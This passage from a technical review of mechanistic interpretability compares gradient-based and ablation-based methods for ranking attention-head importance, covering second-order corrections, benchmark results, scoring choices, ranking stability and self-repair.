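One step lowered the error in 13 of the 14 cases, typically by about a quarter. The paper's text gives reductions of 72% to 90% for attention heads, but those are medians over all heads and prompts. Most heads have small effects that the gradient already estimates to within a few per cent, so the table is a better guide for finding important heads.

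On Pythia-410M with names, a one-step correction more than doubled the error. The replacement changes the heads' outputs so much that the curvature at the starting point doesn't describe the rest of the path well, and the correction overshoots. Using five steps brought the error to 18.03%, slightly below the uncorrected figure. A one-step correction can therefore increase the error when the change is large, and comparing it with a five-step result on a few prompts would reveal this.

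For facts, integrated gradients along separate paths should be exact, yet the error stays between 32% and 64%, and the five-step correction gives almost the same figures. Since the two approximations agree so closely, both have probably converged, so curvature along the path can't explain the remaining error. More likely, the gradients and the exact runs correspond to slightly different interventions. If so, both the corrections and plain attribution patching work better on facts than the table suggests.

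The correction also improves estimates of zero ablation, where attribution patching had median errors of 9% to 19%. One step reduced the median error to 2.2% in GPT-2 on names, 4.7% in Pythia-410M on names and 4.1% in Gemma-2-2B on facts. It also moved L4H11, a missed head in GPT-2, from 27th place to 12th, closer to its true rank of 7th.

### What the second-order correction costs

The program can compute $H\delta$ without building the matrix $H$. It computes the gradient, takes its dot product with $\delta$, and differentiates the result. For one head, this takes a forward pass and two backward passes.

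The difficulty is doing it for all heads at once. Zhang and Wang describe a batched version that covers every head in two backward passes and then reads off each head's share. On Pythia-410M, they report 2.2 seconds per prompt for all components, compared with 0.8 seconds for attribution patching. But if all the heads change together, the share of head $i$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^\top H_{ii}\,\delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j\neq i}\delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j,$$

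and the second term contains its interactions with all the others. For two heads either of which is enough to produce the answer, the batched correction says that removing each one lowers the output by ½, although removing one alone changes nothing. That is sensible as a division of their joint effect, but it is the wrong answer for single-head patching.

Isolating a head's own curvature takes at least one more backward pass per head, which is more computation than patching that head exactly. The table's five-step results closely match integrated gradients computed head by head, which suggests they were also computed that way. If so, the table's accuracy figures don't apply to the faster batched version.

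The reliability score contains $\delta^\top H\delta$, so computing it for a head also gives the one-step correction. Zhang and Wang suggest computing the score for every head and then correcting only the heads that score high, which therefore saves little computation. The score is more useful for choosing which heads to patch exactly. In a test on 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the estimates. These included 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, though only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. Exact patching of only the flagged heads and neurons would therefore find most of the serious errors with less than half the runs needed to patch them all.

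### Learning the errors from exact measurements

Guided-AP, from the October 2026 paper by Zhang, Zheng and Wang, corrects gradient estimates without modeling the network's curvature. It patches a few components exactly, compares the results with their gradient estimates, and uses the errors to adjust the estimates for the other components.

For attention heads, the correction comes from earlier prompts of the same task. Suppose exact patching on three prompts shows that the gradient underestimated a head's importance by 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35, an average of 0.30. If the head's gradient estimate averages 0.15 over a thousand new prompts, adding 0.30 gives a corrected average of 0.45 without exact patching on the new prompts. This works only because a head's error tends to have the same sign across prompts.

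On factual recall, the correction cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but on the names task it increased the error in Qwen2.5-7B by 52%. This is probably because the method takes its exact measurements where a head's gradient estimate is large, and the head's error on those prompts may not be typical of its error on others. Measuring each head on randomly chosen prompts would avoid this problem, but it would use more runs on heads that hardly matter.

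Where the correction helped, it needed an estimated 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as the exact measurements took. In a smaller study, that computation is better used to patch the top heads exactly. Zhang, Zheng and Wang also found that the corrected averages did not clearly recover more of the ten most important heads. Guided-AP therefore improves the accuracy of effect sizes but does not solve the problem of missed heads.

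A second version works on a single prompt. It patches a sample of components with large, medium and small estimates, takes the median error, and adds it to every estimate it hasn't checked. It uses the remaining exact runs on the largest estimates. With 256 exact runs per layer, this lowered the average error in Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time on the largest estimates alone. These tests were on feed-forward neurons, and each layer has 14,336 of them. Sampling isn't worthwhile for a layer with 16 or 32 heads, since one could patch them all.

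### Do local fixes such as GIM help?

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, start from a different kind of vanishing gradient. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two tokens that have the same value vector. Lowering the score of one token moves attention to the other, and the head's output stays the same. If $s_j$ is the attention weight on token $j$, $a_j$ its score before the softmax, and $g_j$ the gradient of the model's output $z$ with respect to $s_j$, then

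$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j\sum_{k\neq j}s_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

The differences $g_j - g_k$ are zero for tokens with the same value, so only tokens with little attention contribute to the sum. For example, scores of 4, 4 and 0 give weights of about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009. If the gradients $g$ are 1, 1 and 0, the gradient for the first score is 0.495 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0045.

GIM (gradient interaction modifications) makes three changes to the backward pass. First, it recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which spreads the weights more evenly. At a temperature of 2, the weights in the example become 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, and the same product rises to 0.030. Second, it holds the normalisation divisor constant, as RelP does. Third, it halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input.

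The halving corrects double counting. Edin and colleagues give the example of a query $4X$ and a key $5X$, whose product at $X = 3$ is 180. Setting $X$ to zero lowers the product by 180, but the gradient estimate is 360 because it counts the effects through the query and the key in full. The second-order correction gives the same answer as the halving. The curvature is 40, so the correction is ½ × 40 × 3² = 180, which reduces the estimated drop from 360 to 180.

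Zhang and Wang argue that such local fixes are incomplete because the error depends on the whole network after the component. They found that the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times larger than that of neurons' activation functions, with almost no correlation between the two. This is good evidence against correcting a score with the curvature of one activation function, but weaker evidence against GIM, which changes every softmax, normalisation and product on the way back from the output, so its changes add up across the later layers. RelP's rules are just as local, and they corrected the estimates for GPT-2 large.

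Their direct test is stronger evidence. GIM had a higher error than plain attribution patching for the top five heads in 12 of 13 cases. For example, the error rose from 18.07% to 54.71% for GPT-2 on names and from 53.19% to 71.35% for Llama-3.1-8B on facts. GIM also recovered fewer of the true top heads. However, in a separate comparison covering all heads in Pythia-410M, it lowered the error from 4.4% to 2.6%. GIM may therefore improve the estimates for typical heads while distorting those for the most important ones.

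Much of this disagreement comes from judging the scores against different effects. Zhang and Wang compare them with the effect of patching one head at a time. Edin and colleagues want to estimate the effect of changing several interacting components together, because a circuit test corrupts everything outside the circuit at once. When two components back each other up, scoring both as important is wrong by Zhang and Wang's standard but right by Edin and colleagues' standard. I would not use GIM to predict the effect of removing a single head, but its poor results on that test don't show that it fails at finding circuits.

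### Results on a shared benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller et al., 2025) tests circuits on a fixed set of models and tasks. It builds circuits of different sizes from a method's edge scores and reports two measures. CPR (higher is better) is the share of the model's performance that the circuits recover, averaged over sizes. CMD (lower is better) is the average distance between the circuits' performance and the full model's.

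Edin and colleagues report that GIM achieved the best results on the benchmark's circuit track. Zhang and Wang ran the benchmark on their own method, with these CMD results:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | EAP-IG | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, names | 0.041 | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
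| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.086 | 0.070 | 0.060 | 0.027 |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 0.045 | 0.054 | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.092 | 0.051 |
| Gemma-2-2B, science questions | 0.037 | 0.043 | 0.024 | 0.017 |

The five-step correction beat both attribution patching and EAP-IG in five of the six cases. EAP-IG was better than attribution patching in GPT-2 and Qwen but worse on all three Gemma tasks, so averaging gradients along a path doesn't always give a circuit that behaves more like the model.

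EAP-IG scored higher than attribution patching on CPR in all six cases, including Gemma-2-2B on names (3.29 against 1.28). But a score above 1 means the circuits did better on the task than the whole model. CPR selects edges by signed score, so it leaves out edges that hurt performance, even though they are part of how the model works. CMD is therefore the better measure for explaining a model's behaviour.

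The benchmark is public, but both sets of results come from teams testing their own methods, and Zhang and Wang's benchmark runs don't include GIM. A neutral comparison would run every method on the same edges and also report errors for individual heads. The corrections are most useful for edges, because even a small model has tens of thousands of them. For heads, exact patching on a small set of prompts is still simpler.

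## Which choices in the scoring change the ranking?

The ranking of heads depends on which tokens a researcher scores, which texts they use and what value they put in place of a removed head. These choices would matter even if the gradients were perfectly accurate, because they also change the ranking from exact ablation. The choice of tokens, called the scoring target, can have a large effect. In two small models, scoring the final answer instead of the reasoning lowered accuracy after pruning by about 30 percentage points.

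### Scoring the answer or the reasoning

Mishra scored heads on the GSM8K maths problems, using models that write out their reasoning before the final answer. A head's score was the average rise in loss, over 128 correctly solved problems, when mean ablation removed the head's contribution. Mishra computed the loss on three sets of tokens: the reasoning, the final answer with the reasoning still in the context, and the final answer with the reasoning deleted.

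The reasoning usually states the answer before the final line does, so the model only has to copy it. With the reasoning in the context, the loss on the answer is close to zero in all four models:

| Model | Loss on the answer | Rise in loss if the reasoning is deleted | Accuracy points lost by scoring the answer instead of the reasoning | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.00065 | 1.65 | 27.6 | 18.8 to 37.3 |
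| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.00020 | 1.54 | 32.2 | 26.4 to 38.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.00009 | 1.46 | −1.1 | −18.6 to 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.00362 | 1.24 | 20.5 | −7.4 to 38.4 |

A loss of 0.00065 corresponds to a probability of 99.94%. This leaves so little loss to explain that the order of most heads is nearly arbitrary. The Spearman correlation between this order and the order from the reasoning tokens was only 0.12 to 0.35.

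The accuracy columns compare the two rankings after removing the same number of heads, enough that pruning by the reasoning-token ranking halved accuracy. In both 1.5-billion-parameter models, the ranking based on the answer gave lower accuracy in all five samples of scoring data. The 7-billion-parameter results are unresolved because Mishra used only three samples, and the differences in the DeepSeek model were −7.2, +22.8 and −18.8 points. The comparison also provides little evidence about lighter pruning, where both rankings might leave accuracy intact.

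Near-zero loss can't be the whole explanation. Deleting the reasoning makes the answer harder to predict and raises the loss well above zero, yet pruning by that target was just as bad. The two smaller models lost 27.6 and 35.9 points. A likely reason is that predicting an answer without reasoning is a different task from writing the reasoning. The reasoning also contains far more tokens than the answer, which makes its scores less noisy. Scoring an equally small sample of reasoning tokens would separate these two explanations.

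Mishra also tried to find heads that matter specifically for reasoning by subtracting each head's score on other text from its score on reasoning. The difference is usually much smaller than either score, but its error is larger. For example, if two scores are 1.0 and 0.9, each with an independent error of 0.05, their difference is 0.1 with an error of 0.07. The ranking based on these differences disagreed with the ordinary ranking no more than two such rankings, computed on different halves of the data, disagreed with each other. The ordinary score is therefore the better guide to which heads to keep.

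### Why gradients have the same problem

Mishra's scores came from ablation, but the log loss causes the same trouble for gradients. Let $p_c$ be the probability of the correct token and $z_v$ the logit of token $v$. The derivative of the loss is $-(1-p_c)$ with respect to the correct token's logit and $p_v$ with respect to any other. By the chain rule, the mask derivative on one token is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h} = -(1-p_c)\left[\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial \xi_h} - \sum_{v \neq c} q_v \frac{\partial z_v}{\partial \xi_h}\right], \qquad q_v = \frac{p_v}{1-p_c}.$$

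The bracket measures how much the head favours the correct token over its competitors. The factor in front shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain.

On a single token, this factor is the same for every head, so it doesn't change their order. When scores are averaged over tokens, though, it weights each token by one minus the probability the model gives it, which can change the ranking. Suppose the model gives 99 answer tokens a probability of 0.9999 and one a probability of 0.9. That one token gets 0.1 of a total weight of 0.1099, or 91%, so the ranking depends mostly on it. Another sample of problems would contain a different hard token and could give a different ranking.

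Ablating a head can move the model out of the region where the loss is nearly flat. Suppose there are only two possible tokens and the correct one leads by 7.3 logits, which gives a loss of about 0.0007. Removing a head that contributes 10 logits to this lead raises the loss to about 2.8, while the estimate from the gradient is a rise of only 0.007.

Using the logit difference as the target removes the factor $1-p_c$. The translation experiments of Maka and colleagues suggest that this matters. The log loss was almost useless in six of their seven cases. Average precision rose to between 0.31 and 0.63 with the difference in log-probability between the right and wrong words, which equals the logit difference for single-token words. Part of the gain may come from comparing the right word with the relevant wrong one instead of the whole vocabulary. Their margin loss, which leaves out examples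 the model already gets right, did better still in five of the seven cases.

Written reasoning rarely has one obvious wrong token to compare with the correct one at each step. Averaging the log loss over all the reasoning tokens is more practical, because the model is uncertain about enough of them that the average doesn't depend on only a few.

### Judging the result by perplexity

Researchers often judge a pruned model by its perplexity, which is the exponential of its average loss per token. Mishra warns that perplexity can miss damage that accuracy reveals, but the evidence is mixed. In the DeepSeek 1.5B model, pruning by the answer target raised the loss on the reasoning by 3.18 more than pruning by the reasoning target did. Perplexity was therefore 24 times as high, which made the damage obvious. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the answer target gave a loss 0.35 lower but an accuracy 20.5 points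 lower, so the two measures clearly conflict if the accuracy result holds up. In the DeepSeek 7B model, the answer target did slightly better on both measures.

Sheth and colleagues found a similar conflict when they pruned 20% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's weights. Their method gave a higher perplexity than Wanda on Wikipedia text, 9.57 against 8.70, but far better accuracy on ARC-Challenge's science questions. Someone who prunes a model for a task should therefore measure accuracy on that task, even if perplexity is easier to compute.

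### Other texts and other training runs

A head's importance partly carries over from one kind of text to another. Michel and colleagues ablated each head on two datasets per model. They tested BERT on two sets of sentence pairs from different genres, and the translation model on news and on noisy text. The effects on the two datasets had a correlation above 0.5, and the heads with the largest effects tended to be the same. A correlation of 0.5 still allows many heads to change rank, although noise in the BLEU and accuracy scores probably lowered it.

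Changing the task has a larger effect. Hao and colleagues found strong correlations between AttAttr scores on MNLI, RTE and MRPC, which all involve judging how two sentences relate in meaning. The important heads for SST-2, which uses film reviews, differed from those for RTE and MRPC. Each task had its own fine-tuned copy of BERT, so some of the differences may come from the training rather than the texts.

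For pruning, the scoring texts should resemble the intended use. Sheth and colleagues scored heads on Wikipedia text instead of reasoning problems and got similar perplexity but generally lower accuracy on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge. They describe this as an observation from development runs and give no figures.

The wording of the prompts can also affect the ranking. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found separate circuits for individual prompts in GPT-2 small, on a task of choosing a singular or plural verb. The prompts followed several sentence templates, which fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but had almost no connections in common across groups. An average over all the templates can therefore describe a mixture of circuits that the model never uses on any one prompt. Scoring each template separately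 before averaging would reveal this.

Retraining the model can also change the ranking. In *Picking the Underused Heads*, Liu and Chen (2023) trained the summarisation model BART-large with three combinations of random seed and learning rate. The mask-gradient scores were similar but not identical across runs, so they averaged them. Removing the highest-ranked heads in each layer then lowered ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with human summaries, by 3.4%, while removing the lowest-ranked lowered it by 0.5%. Liu and Chen don't report how strongly the three rankings agreed. The BERT runs of Prasanna and colleagues, described earlier, agreed only weakly on which heads survived pruning.

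These models all started from the same pretrained weights, so head 5 in one run corresponds to head 5 in another. Heads with the same number don't correspond when models start from different random weights, so Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, matched heads by their attention patterns. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity to the best match in another run was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in layer 5. In deeper layers, the heads with poor matches tended to matter more than others in their layer. A list of important heads thus applies to one set of weights, and someone who retrains the model from scratch has to score the heads again.

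### How many examples are enough?

A head's score varies from one example to the next, and its average over $n$ independent examples has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose two heads have scores of similar size, the standard deviation of each is $c$ times its mean, and the means differ by a fraction $d$. If their errors are independent, separating the means by two standard errors takes about

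$$n = \frac{8c^2}{d^2}$$

examples. For $c = 1$, that is 32 examples if the scores differ by half but 800 if they differ by a tenth. The leading heads therefore settle early, while near-ties further down can keep changing places.

A value of 1 for $c$ is realistic. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the effects of connections between components in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation was often about half the mean for exact patching, but often exceeded the mean for attribution patching. By the formula above, attribution patching would then need at least four times as many examples for the same precision. Maka and colleagues similarly found that when they recomputed the gradients for three heads at a range of attention levels, the dataset average changed steadily, while gradients on individual examples changed sign.

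Méloux and colleagues then tested how much this noise affects the selected connections. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement, a procedure called bootstrapping, and built a circuit from each with EAP-IG. The Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number in either, averaged 0.56. For circuits of equal size, that means sharing about 72% of their connections. The average hides large differences:

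| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Years | – | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Many of the circuits behind the seemingly alarming Llama figures were poor to begin with. On the names task, they changed the models' predictions on 66% to 69% of prompts. When Méloux and colleagues generated fresh prompts instead, the circuits of Llama-3.2-1B had a Jaccard index of 0.86 and changed only 15% of predictions. Fresh samples should vary about as much as bootstrap samples of the same size, so the two experiments probably differed in more than the sampling. The results are a good reason to measure stability each time, but they don't give a general figure for it. They also concern connections, and a model has far more connections than heads.

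A better estimate of each score can reduce the instability. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient along a path by the total change in a component's output. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the gradient at each step by the change during that step, then add the products. If an output rises from 0 to 0.9 in one step and to 1 in the next, with gradients of 1 and 0, EAP-IG gives 0.5 and their method gives 0.9. On repeated samples of 1,000 prompts, the circuits found by their method agreed with each other at least as well as those from EAP-IG, and often better. For AttAttr the two formulas give the same score, because its path changes the attention weights by the same amount at every step.

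Heads with nearly equal scores can repeatedly switch places in a ranking without harm. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) selects the eight heads whose attention best identifies relevant documents. When two random draws of scoring data gave different lists, the lists typically differed by one head at the cut-off. The two swapped heads scored documents similarly (correlation 0.80), so the swap hardly affected the results. The paper ranks heads by attention rather than gradients, but the same can happen at the cut-off of any ranking.

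### Sums, medians and absolute values

A researcher has to combine products of outputs and gradients over vector components, tokens and texts, and the result depends on when the researcher takes the absolute value. For example, the made-up head from the discussion of the mask gradient had products of 0.3 and −0.2 on one input, and −0.4 and 0.1 on the other.

| Where the absolute value comes in | Score |
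|---|---|
| After summing over both inputs | 0.1 |
| After summing within each input | 0.2 |
| On every product separately | 0.5 |

The middle row is the score of Michel and colleagues, and the first row is the score when both inputs are in one batch. Taking the absolute value of every product prevents even the components of one vector from cancelling, so the result no longer estimates the effect of removing the head. *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) gives the formula of Michel and colleagues but describes its own calculation as the absolute value of the product "summed over the batch, sequence, and head-dimension axes". This description could mean the first row or the last, and neither matches the formula.

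Dividing each text's loss by its number of tokens keeps long texts from dominating the score. This division is usually better if the application treats each text as one task.

Replacing the mean over examples with a median limits the influence of outliers, but it can give a score of zero to a head that matters on only a few examples. If removing a head raises the loss by 2 on a tenth of the texts and has no effect on the rest, its mean score is 0.2 and its median is 0. Sheth and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by taking the median of subset averages instead of single examples. They report, without giving figures, that this produced more stable rankings than a plain mean.

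Ranking connections by their median score instead of their summed score can change most of the circuit, depending on the task. Méloux and colleagues report circuit sizes and Jaccard indices for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, from which we can calculate the overlaps. On the years task, the summed scores gave a circuit of 16 connections and the medians gave one of 10, with at most 3 in common. On verb agreement, the 25 connections selected by the sum included all 21 selected by the median.

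### Comparing heads in different layers

Normalising scores within each layer changes how heads in different layers compare, so it also affects how stable the ranking appears. Suppose gradient sizes differed so much between BERT's 12 layers that every head in one layer outscored every head in the next, while the order within each layer was pure chance. Two rankings computed on separate data would still have an expected Spearman correlation of 0.993. That correlation would reveal almost nothing about the individual heads, so stability should also be measured within layers.

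Normalising by layer can't fix a score that depends on the scale of a single head's weights. Doubling a head's value matrix and halving its output projection leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but it halves the gradient with respect to the value matrix. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) tested such rescalings in 66 comparisons of heads within a layer. When heads were ranked by the length of the raw gradient, the top three before and after rescaling typically had only one head in common. Ranking by ablation gave the same top three before and after rescaling in every comparison.

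The mask-gradient score passes this test because the gradient with respect to the head's output halves when that output doubles, so their product stays the same. Scores that use the gradient alone, such as the one Do and colleagues used for Konkani, can fail it.

### What replaces the head

A single backward pass can give a different top head for each replacement value. In this invented example, each head's output is one number, and raising it by 1 lowers the loss by 0.1:

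| Head | Output | Average output | Output on another prompt | Estimated rise in loss: zero | Average | Other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 4 | **0.5** | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.1 | **0.2** | 0 |
| C | 2 | 1 | −2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | **0.4** |

Each of the three estimates is correct for a different intervention, so someone who plans to delete heads should use the estimate for setting them to zero. Mishra scored heads by replacing them with their averages but pruned them by setting them to zero, so removing a head like A could do damage even if its score was zero. The comparison between targets is still fair because every target had this mismatch, but scoring with zeros might have allowed more pruning.

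In practice, different replacement values sometimes select many of the same connections. On the years task, Méloux and colleagues found 16 connections using values from another prompt, and all 16 were among the 28 they found using averages. When they corrupted GPT-2's inputs with random noise, the selected connections changed with the amount of noise.

### Checking a ranking

The following procedure tests a ranking without ablating every head on every text:

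1. Fix the target and the replacement value before computing any scores. Look at the probabilities of the scored tokens, and choose another target if the model is almost certain of nearly all of them.

2. Score the heads on different texts from those used to report the result. When Michel and colleagues chose the best single head for the last encoder-decoder layer on the test set itself, keeping only that head cost 13.56 BLEU points. When they chose it on one test set and measured the loss on another, it cost 18.89. The test sets differed, but choosing and testing on the same data tends to make a selection look better than it is.

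3. Split the scoring texts into random halves, rank the heads on each half, and report the Spearman correlation, both overall and within layers, and the overlap at the intended cut-off. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a mean Jaccard index above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples as a minimum. For lists of 20 heads, that means sharing about 18.

4. On new texts, ablate the top heads and those on both sides of the cut-off. If heads just above and below it have similar effects, it doesn't matter which ones the ranking selects. If one just below it has a large effect, the cut-off is in the wrong place or the score has missed something.

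5. Compare the selected heads with many random sets that contain the same number of heads from each layer. If the selected set does more damage than all 19 random sets, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 20. With three random sets, it is 1 in 4. Three are too few for another reason: one of three early-layer heads that Mishra drew at random from a 7B model turned out to be worth 45 accuracy points.

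The ablation results in step 4 are noisy too. In *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, Basavaraj and Kumar (2026) removed one direction from each head's output and measured the change in loss on two sets of 64 short documents. The Spearman correlation between the changes on the two sets was 0.80 in GPT-2, 0.53 in Pythia-410M and 0.42 in Pythia-160M. They call an effect reliable if this correlation is at least 0.6 and unresolvable if it is below 0.3. Removing a whole head is a larger change, so its effect may be easier to measure.

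Such noise limits how well any gradient score can appear to agree with ablation. If the split-half correlation is 0.42 for the ablation effects and 0.90 for the gradient scores, even two measures of the same underlying quantity would correlate at only about $\sqrt{0.42 \times 0.90} = 0.61$ on samples of that size. A correlation of 0.55 would then be close to the best possible, and more ablation data would be needed before attributing the remaining disagreement to the gradient score.

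## Why do most heads look dispensable while a few carry most of the effect?

Most heads look dispensable partly because researchers usually remove them one at a time, and the rest of the model then compensates for much of the loss. Some heads also add little to begin with, and some tests can't detect the damage. But the difference in importance is partly real, because trained models contain small groups of heads that perform specific functions, and removing such a group can eliminate an ability.

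### One head at a time

When Michel and colleagues removed the 96 encoder self-attention heads of their translation model one at a time, only 8 removals changed BLEU significantly, and half of those raised it. The largest loss was 0.53 points. They also cut one layer at a time down to its single best head. When they chose that head on one dataset and tested on another, the cut made no significant difference to performance in half of the translation model's layers and in all 12 of BERT's.

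None of these tests removed heads from several layers at once, and the effects of removing single heads don't add up to the effect of removing many together. Adding the published changes for all 96 encoder heads gives a gain of 2.56 points, which would imply that the model translates better with no encoder self-attention. A baseline score 0.03 points too low would explain this apparent gain, because the sum counts that error 96 times, but not why removing 80% of those heads together lowered the score by about 6 points.

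### How later layers make up for a loss

Heads can look dispensable partly because of self-repair, in which other heads compensate for the ones removed. The first known case comes from the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, where three name-mover heads copy the right name to the output. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) removed all three together by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences about three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads raised the logit of the right name.

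The eight strongest of these are called "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of them behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, one attends more to the name that appears twice, and one seems to track the subjects of clauses.

Some of the recovery comes from two heads that lower the correct name's logit in the intact model. The name movers promote that name, and once they are removed, the two heads lower its logit less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) compared the contribution of every later component before and after the removal, and attributed 39% of the total change to these two heads.

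In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed whole attention layers, rather than individual heads, from a 7-billion-parameter model recalling facts. The model compensated in two ways. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late feed-forward layers that had been lowering the top token's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

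*Interpretability in the Wild* suggested that self-repair comes from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that the model learns to work without them. The model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general cause. They speculate that training may occasionally break a component, which would also reward robustness, but nobody has tested this.

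Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads on general text, using up to a million tokens per model. They compared the change in the right token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to that logit if nothing else in the model changes:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}.$$

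If a head directly adds 0.5 to a logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some repair on the tokens where their direct effect was largest. The repair was rarely complete on average and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens it was larger than the head's direct effect, so removing the head raised the logit.

One source of repair involves no other head at all. The final normalisation layer divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. Removing a helpful head usually shortens the stream, so the layer divides by less and all the remaining contributions grow. If the factor falls from $S$ to $S'$, then in a head with no other later effects

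$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Bigl(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Bigr)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts the share at 4.5% or less. The two figures come from different models and components, but the choice of output probably matters too. Ahmad and colleagues measured the gap between two sets of answers, and rescaling barely changes a gap. If the output in the example above were a gap of 3 instead of a logit of 15, it would change by 0.06 − 0.51 = −0.45, which is close to the full direct effect.

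Ahmad and colleagues also question whether backups switch on at all. They asked four models whether statements were true, found one or two neurons per model that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict, and turned down the signal from those neurons in steps. They then measured how much other components contributed to the verdict at each step. Within the normal range, the contribution of a component $r$ followed a straight line,

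$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when they carry the signal of the opposite statement. A component with a negative slope works against the signal in the intact model, and its opposition fades as the signal does. Of 81 later components, 52 had a clearly negative slope and 16 a clearly positive one. On the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, all with negative slopes.

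This is good evidence that much of the compensation is gradual. It doesn't establish how common the opposing components are, because Ahmad and colleagues chose candidates whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. They also checked the lines at doses between those used to fit them, so another smooth curve might do as well.

Gradual repair lowers a head's gradient score and its ablation effect equally, but sudden repair lowers only the ablation effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to the right answer's logit, and a later head always subtracts 0.7 times whatever the first one adds. Removing the first head lowers the logit by 0.3, and the gradient estimate is also 0.3 because the backward pass runs through the later head. Suppose instead that a backup head adds 0.7 only once the first head's contribution falls below 0.5. Removing the first head still lowers the logit by 0.3, but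 the gradient estimate on the intact model is 1.

### Removable alone, but not together

Self-repair protects a model only while the components that provide it remain. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small, and the logit difference, initially 2.57, changed by 0.28. Removing the eight backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. Single-head ablations therefore miss almost half of the joint damage.

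A score computed on the intact model can't reliably find the backups. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can have the same output, gradient and ablation effect as a head that does nothing, so no score based on those three could separate them. Their method, CoAx, ablates each head in the intact model and again with the name movers removed, then ranks heads by how much the effect grows. The table shows how well different scores find the eight backups. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so random guessing gives 0.5.

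| Score | State of the model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single-head ablation | intact | 0.60 |
| EAP-IG | intact | 0.58 |
| Attribution patching | intact | 0.65 |
| AtP\* with GradDrop | intact | 0.67 |
| Gradient | name movers removed | 0.77 |
| Growth in AtP\* score | both | 0.94 |
| Growth in ablation effect (CoAx) | both | 0.94 |

The second-to-last row is encouraging for anyone who relies on gradients. The scores fail on the intact model because that model contains too little information about the backup heads, and recomputing them after the removal fixes most of this.

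However, the high figures partly reflect how the eight heads were chosen. *Interpretability in the Wild* picked the heads with the largest direct effect after the removal, so any method that also uses measurements from the model after the removal has an advantage. Two further tests support CoAx. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUC for the backups fell to about 0.40. When they removed the name movers but held the heads CoAx picked at their normal outputs, the logit difference dropped sharply, which shows that the change in those heads had been sustaining the answer.

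CoAx needs to know which heads to remove first. Shapley values avoid this by averaging over every possible set. If $v(S)$ is the model's performance when only the heads in $S$ are on, and there are $n$ heads in total, the Shapley value of head $h$ is

$$\phi_h = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{h\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{h\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

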